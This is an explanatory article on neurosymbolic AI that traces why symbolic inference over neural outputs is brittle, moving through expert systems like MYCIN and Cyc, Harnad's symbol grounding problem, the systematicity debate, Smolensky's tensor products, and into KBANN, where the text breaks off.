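# Neurosymbolic reasoning: why symbolic inference is brittle on neural outputs, and the hybrid systems built to address it

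## Rules, symbols and neural outputs

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step until the function's outputs come close to the answers in a set of examples. Networks work directly on photographs, sound and text. A symbolic system works on discrete labels with an intended meaning, such as "red light" or the digit 3, and derives conclusions from them with if-then rules that a person can read and check.

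Researchers have tried to combine symbolic rules with neural networks since the late 1980s, and the idea has now spread well beyond specialists. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers already play a central part in developing the leading language models. Rules and networks are hard to combine because a rule gives a correct conclusion only if its inputs are correct and mean what the rule's author intended. A network instead produces graded guesses, and its training determines what those guesses respond to. Symbolic inference on such outputs tends to be brittle, meaning that it works on the cases its designers foresaw and fails sharply on inputs slightly outside them.

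### Facts, rules and chaining

The usual notation for rules comes from logic programming, in which a programmer writes down what is true and a general-purpose procedure works out what follows. A predicate is a named property or relation, for example "hears the alarm". Applying it to a particular person or thing gives a statement that is true or false, such as "Mary hears the alarm". A fact is a statement assumed to be true from the start. An inference rule has a conclusion and one or more conditions, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions hold.

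Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, use a small program about a burglar alarm. It has three rules:

- There is an alarm if there is an earthquake.
- There is an alarm if there is a burglary.
- X calls if there is an alarm and X hears the alarm.

The variable X can stand for anybody. Suppose the facts are "there is a burglary" and "Mary hears the alarm". The burglary satisfies the condition of the middle rule, so there is an alarm. The alarm and the fact that Mary hears it satisfy both conditions of the rule about calling, with Mary as X, so Mary calls. Working from facts to a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining.

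Backward chaining starts from the question. To find out whether Mary calls, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and turns the rule's conditions into new questions: is there an alarm, and does Mary hear it? The facts include that Mary hears it. For the alarm, there are two rules, and the burglary satisfies one of them. Forward and backward chaining give the same result, but backward chaining has the practical advantage of ignoring everything irrelevant to the question, such as whether some other neighbour hears the alarm.

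If someone adds the fact that John hears the alarm, the program concludes that John calls, although nobody wrote a rule about John. This is an example of compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts because the whole is computed from the parts and the way they are joined. The principle is familiar from linguistics, where the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how grammar combines them. AI researchers now test for it. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026), for example, distinguishes between new objects, relations absent from training, and chains of several rules.

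Logic programs commonly treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it, a convention called negation as failure. If a power surge sets off the alarm, the burglar alarm program will conclude that there is no alarm and that nobody calls, because none of its rules covers power surges. The prerequisite rules of a task are the rules, background facts and exceptions that somebody must write down before inference can reach the right answer. A burglar alarm needs only a few, but nobody has a complete list for driving a car.

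### What a neural classifier outputs

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. A digit reader, for example, takes the pixels of an image and has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into values that look like probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. For three classes with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A yes-or-no question needs only one output between 0 and 1 for the probability of "yes", since the probability of "no" is the remainder.

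Softmax guarantees only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. Given a picture of the letter B, a digit reader still spreads a total probability of one over the ten digits, because it has no class for "none of these". A network can also assign 0.99 to a wrong class.

Inside the network, the fourth output is just the fourth number in a row. It comes to stand for the digit 3 if the training examples include images of threes labelled 3, so that training rewards a high value there and penalises high values in the other outputs. Without such labels, "3" is only what the programmer intends the output to mean. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long asked how a symbol inside a machine becomes linked to the things it is supposed to stand for, a question known as the symbol grounding problem.

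### A concept extractor followed by an inference layer

In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet sort the ways of combining neural networks and rules into nine patterns, building on an earlier classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. In one of Kautz's patterns, the cascade, a network turns raw input into symbols, which a symbolic program then takes as its input. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call the neural stage the concept extractor and the symbolic stage the inference layer, using "concept" for what other authors call a symbol.

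In the digit-sum task, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and learns to give their sum, which is the label. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the label 9. The concept extractor is a digit reader that processes each image separately. The inference layer holds one rule: the answer is Z if the first image shows the digit N1, the second shows N2, and Z equals N1 plus N2. In DeepProbLog, the programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues developed, the whole system takes two lines of code, one to declare the network as a predicate and one for the rule.

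The inference layer can use the network's uncertainty. Suppose the network is given an image of a 0 and an image of a 1. It assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. Only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 1. Their probabilities are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.50. A system that kept only the most probable digit for each image would also answer 1, but it would not show that this answer has a probability of only 0.50.

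*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) made the traffic task a standard example. The input is a dashboard camera image, the label is "stop" or "go", and there are three yes-or-no symbols: red light, green light and pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the rule does not use the green light. Suppose the extractor gives probabilities of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. If we treat these as independent, the probability that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

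If the rule only requires the car to stop when there is a pedestrian or a red light, both "stop" and "go" are consistent with it on a clear road. The method of calculation that Marconato, Vergari and colleagues describe would then divide the probability evenly between the two. The later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues removes this ambiguity with a rule that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

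The example simplifies a real data set, BDD-OIA, which *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced. It contains 22,924 five-second video clips. Paid online workers labeled each clip, choosing from four driving actions and 21 explanations. Street scenes are crowded, and most of what a camera records has no bearing on what the driver should do.

Both tasks use the same arithmetic, called weighted model counting. The system goes through every possible assignment of values to the symbols, keeps those that satisfy both the rules and the answer in question, and adds up their probabilities. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) generalises this into a definition of the whole field, in which a neurosymbolic model consists of a logic, which selects assignments, and a neural "belief", which weights them. A network could in principle learn the arithmetic too,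 but Marra and colleagues explain why that is less safe. If two independent events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14, but a generic network given those two numbers may output any value, and restricting its output to between 0 and 1 does not make it correct.

Training data usually includes only the final label. The digit reader is trained on pairs of images labeled with their sum, without labels for the individual digits. The training procedure computes the probability the pipeline gave to the correct sum and adjusts the reader to raise it. This end-to-end training avoids the need for concept supervision, meaning labels for the symbols in between, which are expensive to collect. However, the reader has to learn the digits indirectly, through the rule.

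### The trade-off between rules and end-to-end training

Explicit rules carry over to new combinations of known parts and to longer inputs, because the same steps apply whatever the parts are and however many there are. But they need a vocabulary of symbols, a set of rules complete enough for the task, and input already in symbolic form. A network trained end to end without built-in rules needs none of these, but it may not learn the rule. Training rewards any function that gives the right answers on the training examples, including many that differ from the rule on other inputs.

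To extend the digit-sum task to two-digit numbers, a programmer only has to tell the inference layer how to turn a row of digits into a number, by multiplying by ten and adding the next digit. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), the first paper on the language, Manhaeve and colleagues put a digit reader trained only on single-digit sums into the two-digit program without further training. It got 93.4% of the two-digit sums right. A system trained on 15,000 two-digit sums got 95.2%, a difference that was not significant. The ordinary network they used for comparison had one output for each possible sum, 19 for single digits and 199 for two-digit numbers, and could not accept numbers of varying length.

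The rule for addition stays exact at any length, but the neural network reading the digits is less likely to get them all right as the numbers get longer. If it is right 98.6% of the time on each digit, it reads two digits correctly about 97% of the time, four digits about 95%, and the twenty digits of two ten-digit numbers only about 75%. The advantage of rules on longer inputs therefore depends partly on the quality of the symbols. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* reports that correct symbols were necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations. Marra and colleagues describe better performance on unfamiliar combinations as a hypothesis, with encouraging results in structured settings such as longer digit sequences and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks.

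Testing on longer inputs is also a convenient way to check whether a network has learned a rule, since the rule for addition is the same for numbers of any length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits per number and tests them on 20 to 60. Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind current language models, struggle with longer sums unless the input includes extra markers that number the positions. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, in general, no training algorithm can guarantee a transformer that works at every length, and that even for a restricted class the training strings would have to be impractically long. In experiments, transformers often handle inputs longer than those in training, for example going from 50 to 150 symbols, before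 their accuracy falls. Networks can also learn different functions for the same task, as the title of *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) indicates.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines a network that accurately predicts the paths of planets. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers gave it a small amount of new data and looked at how it extrapolated to the forces acting on the planets. The force law they recovered from its answers was nonsensical.

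Networks may still learn rules. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, on tasks a simple program could solve perfectly, the internal representations of a variety of networks closely match symbolic structures. It also notes that networks outperform every known symbolic algorithm on most natural language tasks, because language requires statistical judgement as well as rules. Nobody knows how to write the missing rule set for these tasks.

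### Where the join can break

Marra and colleagues single out two major challenges for hybrid systems, shared meaning between the two halves and the cost of computation. The pipeline can fail at other points as well:

- The concept extractor may output the wrong symbol, reading a 7 as a 1, and the rules will then derive a wrong answer from it without any error of their own.
- If the extractor hands over only its most probable symbol, the inference layer treats a guess of 51% as a certainty.
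- Even with perfect symbols, a case that no rule covers, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, leads to a wrong answer or to none.
- After end-to-end training, the output named "red light" may respond to pedestrians too, a reasoning shortcut that correct final answers conceal.
- Every additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of possible assignments, so that twenty symbols already give more than a million and exact inference can become too slow to use.

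## Expert systems, brittleness and the symbol grounding problem, 1976–1990

Early AI programs worked only with symbols and rules. They were brittle even though people typed in the symbols, which ruled out errors from a neural network misreading an image.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out the theory behind this way of building AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns such as those in a computer's memory, and combines them into structures called expressions. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. If the expression designates a process, such as a step in a program,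 the machine can also carry out that process.

The hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action, meaning that the system can behave in ways that suit its goals and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

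They offered this as an empirical claim that "could indeed be false". Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and then wrote programs that modelled the recordings. They also argued that no rival theory was comparably precise, an argument that is much weaker now that neural networks handle language so well. The evidence for sufficiency was incomplete from the start, because most of the programs handled one kind of task each, and it was unclear how to get from such programs to "any real situation".

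### MYCIN and the edge of its competence

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, usually as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, one of the best known, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. One of its rules is that if bacteria are round, grow in chains and keep the colour of a laboratory dye called the Gram stain, then the organism is a streptococcus, with a strength of 0.7 where the maximum is 1.

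John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes a consultation with MYCIN. The program asked for the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results. The doctor answered in single words or standard phrases, so the program never had to interpret free text. It then recommended a course of antibiotics and could explain its reasoning.

MYCIN's developers report in *The Problem of Evaluation* that specialists approved about 75% of its advice in each of two early studies. The developers could not tell whether this was a good result, because they did not know how often specialists approve of one another's advice. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

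Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summary, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all one hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

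The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The best faculty member reached 62.5%, with 50 favourable ratings out of 80 to MYCIN's 52. With only ten cases and a margin of two ratings, the study shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. The rules helped most where people forget things, because MYCIN checked for risk factors every time. For example, five of the human prescribers missed a case of tuberculous meningitis in which the clue was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission.

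However, the study tested only the inference. Doctors had already examined the patients and written up their findings, which is the work a concept extractor does in a hybrid system.

MYCIN did much worse outside its field. It had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy reports that when the user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the untreated diarrhoea long before then. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program replied "unrecognized response" when the user entered the name of an unfamiliar bacterium. The cholera answer is the more dangerous failure, because it doesn't warn the user that anything is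 wrong.

McCarthy called expert systems brittle, partly because they usually give no sign when they reach their limits. As of 1984 nobody had put MYCIN into production use. Some of the experts McCarthy asked would have been content to sell it to doctors if somebody kept its rules up to date, while others thought it unusable outside experiments.

### Why the list of exceptions has no natural end

Keeping the rules up to date took a lot of work. According to *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980), doctors generally preferred the antibiotic nafcillin to the similar methicillin for staphylococcal infections, because medical journals had linked methicillin to a kidney disorder. Each such report required another change to MYCIN's rules. Developers had to collect this knowledge from specialists and articles and write it down piece by piece. AI researchers called this the knowledge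 acquisition bottleneck, because a system's size was limited more by the work of collecting rules than by the speed of inference.

More labour would not have been enough, as the standard example of birds shows. Suppose a program has the rule that X flies if X is a bird. The rule is wrong for penguins and ostriches, so the programmer adds two exceptions. The rule is still wrong for chicks, dead birds, birds with a broken wing and birds in small cages. The difficulty of listing every condition on which a rule depends is called the qualification problem.

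Logic offers a neater way to write the exceptions. The programmer can change the rule to "X flies if X is a bird and X is not abnormal" and add separate rules that classify penguins, injured birds and so on as abnormal. Under negation as failure, the program treats a bird as normal unless it can derive that the bird is abnormal. Given only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies, but this conclusion no longer follows once somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. The flying rule stays the same however many exceptions turn up, but a person still has to think of each one and write it down.

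In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) describe a medical expert who enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. The rule works in many consultations until a wrong diagnosis reveals that patients sometimes lie. The expert then has to list the subjects people lie about, such as drug use or insanity in the family, and that list changes with social attitudes. The rule looked complete to the expert, who already knew what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program had only the names, and Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd point out that arbitrary codes would have served it equally well.

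### Cyc

Douglas Lenat and colleagues believed brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck both came from a lack of general knowledge about the world. People who run out of specialist knowledge fall back on general knowledge, and they learn new things by comparing them with what they already know. In 1984 Lenat's group at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Austin, Texas, began entering this general knowledge by hand into a system called Cyc.

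Lenat and colleagues planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 mostly one-paragraph articles, along with the common sense its writers expected readers to have. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated that data entry would take about 150 person-years and could be done within roughly a decade. The common sense was harder to encode. One example, suggested by McCarthy, was a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To infer this, a program needs to be told that people react only to events they are aware of, that a person must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies.

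Cyc was meant to work out exceptions from such general knowledge. For the doctor's question, the expert only has to say that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc's existing entry for querying links to more general entries for communicating and remembering. Those entries state the preconditions that the listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. Cyc negates each precondition to get six exceptions to the doctor's rule. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to give the true answer, or misremembered it.

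Lenat and colleagues did not regard the six as a complete list. A deaf patient might never hear the question, and the doctor might take the silence for "I don't know". Closer analysis of each step would always produce more exceptions, though gradually less likely ones. Cyc therefore left the qualification problem unsolved, but replaced the work of writing exceptions for every rule with that of writing general knowledge once. This helps only if the general knowledge is manageable in size.

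In 1985, Lenat and colleagues proposed tracking how many new common-sense entries each new encyclopedia article required. The number was then in the dozens. They guessed that it would settle at about 0.1 after a few thousand articles, and said that if it did not fall, the knowledge base might need a different organisation to stop it from exploding in size. By 2017 Cyc contained about 1.5 million terms and some 24 million facts and rules. These totals far exceed the "first few thousand facts" that the 1985 article expected to matter most, but they do not show whether the rate per article ever fell as predicted.

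Lenat (1995) wrote that the group had started "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative. They hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to gather more through language understanding and machine learning. This did not happen on schedule, and people went on writing most of the rules by hand. Machine-learning researchers such as Pedro Domingos have judged the project a failure because it never stopped needing hand-written knowledge and the system did not learn by itself. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of the project, Cyc's developers still blame the brittleness of expert systems mainly on missing common sense, and give the example of a skin-disease program whose rules are useless outside its own field.

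### Harnad's argument

Cyc's entry for patients connects to entries for people, medical care and health, which are themselves only symbols. Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that no number of such connections can give a symbol its meaning. The argument concerns models of the human mind, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbol system manipulates its symbols according to rules that depend only on their shapes, and never on what they mean.
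2. People can interpret the whole system as being about something, but the meaning they find there comes from their own heads, as it does with the words in a book.
3. Inside the system, a definition only leads from symbols to further symbols.
4. Human thoughts have meaning for the person who thinks them, without an outside interpreter.
5. Therefore thinking cannot be symbol manipulation alone, and at least some symbols must get their meaning from something that is not a symbol.

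Harnad illustrates the point about definitions with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the learner never reaches the meaning of any of them. Scholars can decipher ancient scripts from texts alone because they already have a first language and experience of the world.

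The example resembles John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rule book. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish Searle's argument from Harnad's. Searle asked whether a computer could understand anything, and he meant his argument to apply to neural networks as well as symbolic systems. Harnad asked only how symbols inside a machine could have meaning. He directed the question at purely symbolic systems and believed it had an answer.

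Defenders of symbolic AI, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". On this view, a camera and other devices could be attached to a finished reasoning program. Harnad objected that picking out the things a symbol refers to is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and cannot be left to such devices.

In Harnad's own proposal, when a person sees a horse, the brain forms an internal copy of the image on the retina, called an iconic representation. Such copies are enough to judge whether two views are alike, but not to recognise a horse, because there are endlessly many of them and those of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. Recognition needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever might be confused with them. The name "horse"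 attaches to that representation and becomes an elementary symbol.

Elementary symbols can then be combined into new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the definition "zebra = horse and stripes" gives "zebra" a meaning too, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the distinguishing features from sensory copies paired with feedback about their names. The network would connect the symbols to the world, which symbol systems cannot do alone, and the symbols would allow parts to be combined systematically, which Harnad, following Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, thought networks could not do.

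Harnad's proposal resembles the concept extractor and inference layer of later systems, with two differences. His network receives feedback on the names themselves, which is concept supervision, while many later systems learn only from the final label. He also rejected a separate symbolic module. He wanted the sensory representations to constrain how the system combines its symbols, whereas the inference layer in a cascade receives only the extractor's output, not the image. The proposal was a sketch, with no working system or experiment.

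Harnad also blamed ungrounded symbols for the endless exceptions that defeat expert systems, and compared adding more rules to following a dictionary's circular definitions a little further. This part of his argument is weaker, because a system that recognised every bird perfectly would still have no rule about birds in cages, and a horse in a striped blanket would still fit the definition of a zebra as a horse with stripes. Grounded symbols and complete rules are separate requirements, and a hybrid system can fail to meet either.

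### Which grounding problem to solve

Harnad conceded in a footnote that the argument applies only to models of the mind. If a program does its job with ungrounded symbols, as an automated dictionary might, nothing is wrong with it. Harnad expected grounding to improve performance mainly in robotics and machine vision.

The robotics researcher Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. Müller (2015) reports in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that Steels asked whether a robot with a body, sensors and pattern recognition could build up its own links between objects, concepts and symbols and use them to communicate about the world. Steels required that the robots act without remote control or human intervention once the experiment starts. Müller objects that programmers still decided what counts as successful communication and chose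 the settings that achieve it. On this view, the robots model part of what language does without actually doing it.

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a much stricter standard, called zero semantic commitment. A solution may not build meanings into the system or rely on someone outside it to supply them. Müller argues that nothing can meet this condition. He reasons that a symbol has meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, and that a system without goals cannot succeed or fail at anything. But building in or supplying goals would violate the condition.

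Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, think Harnad's symbol grounding problem is badly posed. They use Steels's distinction between the symbols of computer science, which are discrete items in a memory, and the symbols of human culture, whose meanings people negotiate and change. Harnad starts with the computer's symbols and asks how to attach them to the world, whereas Taniguchi and colleagues would start with the human ones, because a robot that lives among people has to follow a language that keeps changing.

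The dispute has since extended to language models, which learn from text and represent words as lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of these models can overcome the grounding problem, particularly those trained further on people's judgements of their answers, because such training ties their internal states to the world through a causal history. They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

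Müller divides the problem into a hard and an easy part, following the philosopher David Chalmers's division of the problem of consciousness. The hard part is explaining how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which involves conscious experience, and robots like Steels's do not address it. The easy part is explaining the behaviour and function of meaning and reproducing them in machines. Müller considers only the easy part urgent, and it is also the part that matters for a system that reasons over neural outputs. The inference layer in the traffic example can work without understanding what a red light is, provided that the output named "red light" is high when there is a red light and low when there is none, including at night, in snow and on streets unlike those in the training data.

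## The dispute over compositionality and the first hybrid networks, 1988–1999

When Harnad suggested that a network could give symbols their meaning, researchers were already arguing over whether networks could handle symbolic structure at all. Interest in neural networks had revived in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a training procedure that calculates how much each connection weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. Psychologists and computer scientists who took such networks as models of the mind called their approach connectionism, and many of them hoped to explain thinking without symbols or explicit rules.

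### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on this programme in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They defended what they called the classical view, that thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, and that mental processes depend on how those parts are combined. Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems are classical in this sense.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence is that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They named this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Unlike grammar, vocabulary does work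 like a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" and not "conifer".

Sentences such as "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" are systematically related because they consist of the same words in the same pattern, and each word makes the same contribution to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended this to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share parts as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same holds for most animals, since it would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

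Inference also depends on shared parts. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both sentences. Some connectionists proposed that a word's meanings in different contexts are similar rather than identical. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had defined a kind of similarity that would keep such inferences valid.

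Nothing about a neural network guarantees systematicity. A designer can give a network a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". Splitting the thought into features does not help if the features are "John as lover" and "the girl as beloved", because "John as beloved" is then a separate feature, unconnected to "John as lover". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, since engineers can build an ordinary computer out of network units and run a symbolic program on it. But the symbols would then explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware. Connectionists therefore had to either leave systematicity unexplained or concede that their networks were implementations of the classical theory.

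An older argument for the classical view rests on the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that this ability was essential to human thought, citing sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anybody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed memory limits, and noted that people easily follow long chains of clauses like those in the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built", where each new clause follows the last instead of interrupting it. The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it can be made with short, ordinary sentences alone.

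The argument shows that a network architecture does not guarantee systematicity, but it does not rule out that a particular network could acquire systematic representations through training rather than design. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that the symbolic models of the time were brittle, coping badly when none of their methods applied, and suggested that the programs might not be smart enough. They saw no reason why a classical system could not apply a rule to a degree, depending on how nearly its conditions hold, and observed that existing networks also failed abruptly when given incomplete information.

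### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began from this attack and looked for a third option. The difficulty is variable binding, the programmer's term for recording which value belongs to which variable, for example that John is the lover and the girl is the beloved. Most networks of the 1980s handled this by reserving a separate bank of units for each position. Smolensky's earlier, shorter paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, lists the drawbacks. The number of banks sets a rigid limit on the length of the structure, and the representation cannot reflect similarities between positions.

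In a tensor product representation, each role in a structure and each filler of a role has its own vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products. The whole structure is the sum of these grids, all stored on the same units. A structure with fillers f₁ and f₂ in roles r₁ and r₂ is f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂, where ⊗ stands for this multiplication.

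Suppose that fillers have three features, male, female and human, so that John is (1, 0, 1) and the girl is (0, 1, 1). The lover role is (1, 0) and the beloved role is (0.6, 0.8). Binding John to the lover role puts a 1 in the first column of the grid for "male" and for "human", and zeros elsewhere. Binding the girl to the beloved role adds 0.6 and 0.8 to the rows for "female" and "human". The sum represents "John loves the girl":

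| | First role unit | Second role unit |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.0 | 0 |
| Female | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Human | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Swapping the fillers produces a different grid, with 0.6 and 0.8 in the row for "male" and 1 and 0 in the row for "female". Adding up the fillers without their roles would give the same vector, (1, 1, 2), for both sentences.

To find the lover, the network multiplies each row by the lover role's vector, (1, 0), entry by entry, and adds up the results for that row. This returns the first column, (1, 0.6, 1.6). The correct answer is John alone, (1, 0, 1), but the result also includes 0.6 times the girl. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. For roles whose vectors have length one, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the roles were at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the intrusion would be zero.

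The network can also read out the fillers exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Instead of the role's own vector, it uses an unbinding vector, which gives 1 when multiplied with that role and 0 with every other role. For the lover this is (1, −0.75). Applied to the grid, it gives 1 − 0 = 1 for male, 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for female and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 for human, which are exactly John's values. However, computing the unbinding vectors requires the full set of roles, and the more alike two roles are, the larger the numbers in these vectors and the more they amplify any noise in the grid.

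Two role units can keep at most two roles completely separate. Adding a third causes some interference rather than sudden failure, which Smolensky considered an advantage over a fixed number of banks. But it also causes a problem for symbolic programs, because a rule that needs to know who loves whom then receives a blend of several people. The grids also grow quickly: a hundred filler units and ten role units need 1,000 binding units, and another level of nesting with ten more role units needs 10,000.

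Better role vectors don't prevent every confusion. If the network stores the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" on the same units, using the roles "first" and "second", the sum contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters. The pairs "ad" and "cb" give the same sum. Smolensky showed that roles based on neighbours, such as "comes before b", avoid this confusion but cause others. For instance, if each letter's role is defined by its neighbours on both sides, "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of bindings.

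Smolensky wanted the network to work on the whole grid at once, weighing many soft constraints in parallel, with symbols as a useful description of the grid's contents. He expected a network that reproduced a symbolic program to be "just as brittle" as the original, though it might be faster and tolerate hardware faults better.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They objected that a tensor product does not literally contain its constituents, as a sentence contains its words, so the constituents cannot cause anything. They also argued that systematicity has to follow from the theory as a matter of law, whereas a network with tensor products could just as easily handle one sentence about John and not the other. By the mid-1990s several other researchers had offered networks of their own as counterexamples. According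 to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them succeeded. The two sides disagreed about what would count as an explanation, so a working network could not settle the dispute.

### How KBANN turns rules into a network

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin worked on the more practical problem of how to use rules that are roughly right but incomplete. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that translates a set of rules into a network and then improves it with examples. Each condition or conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each dependency between them becomes a connection.

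KBANN uses ordinary units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and applies the logistic function, which maps large positive numbers to values near 1 and large negative numbers to values near 0. KBANN assigns a weight of 4 to every condition that must hold and −4 to every condition that must not. It sets the bias to 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must hold.

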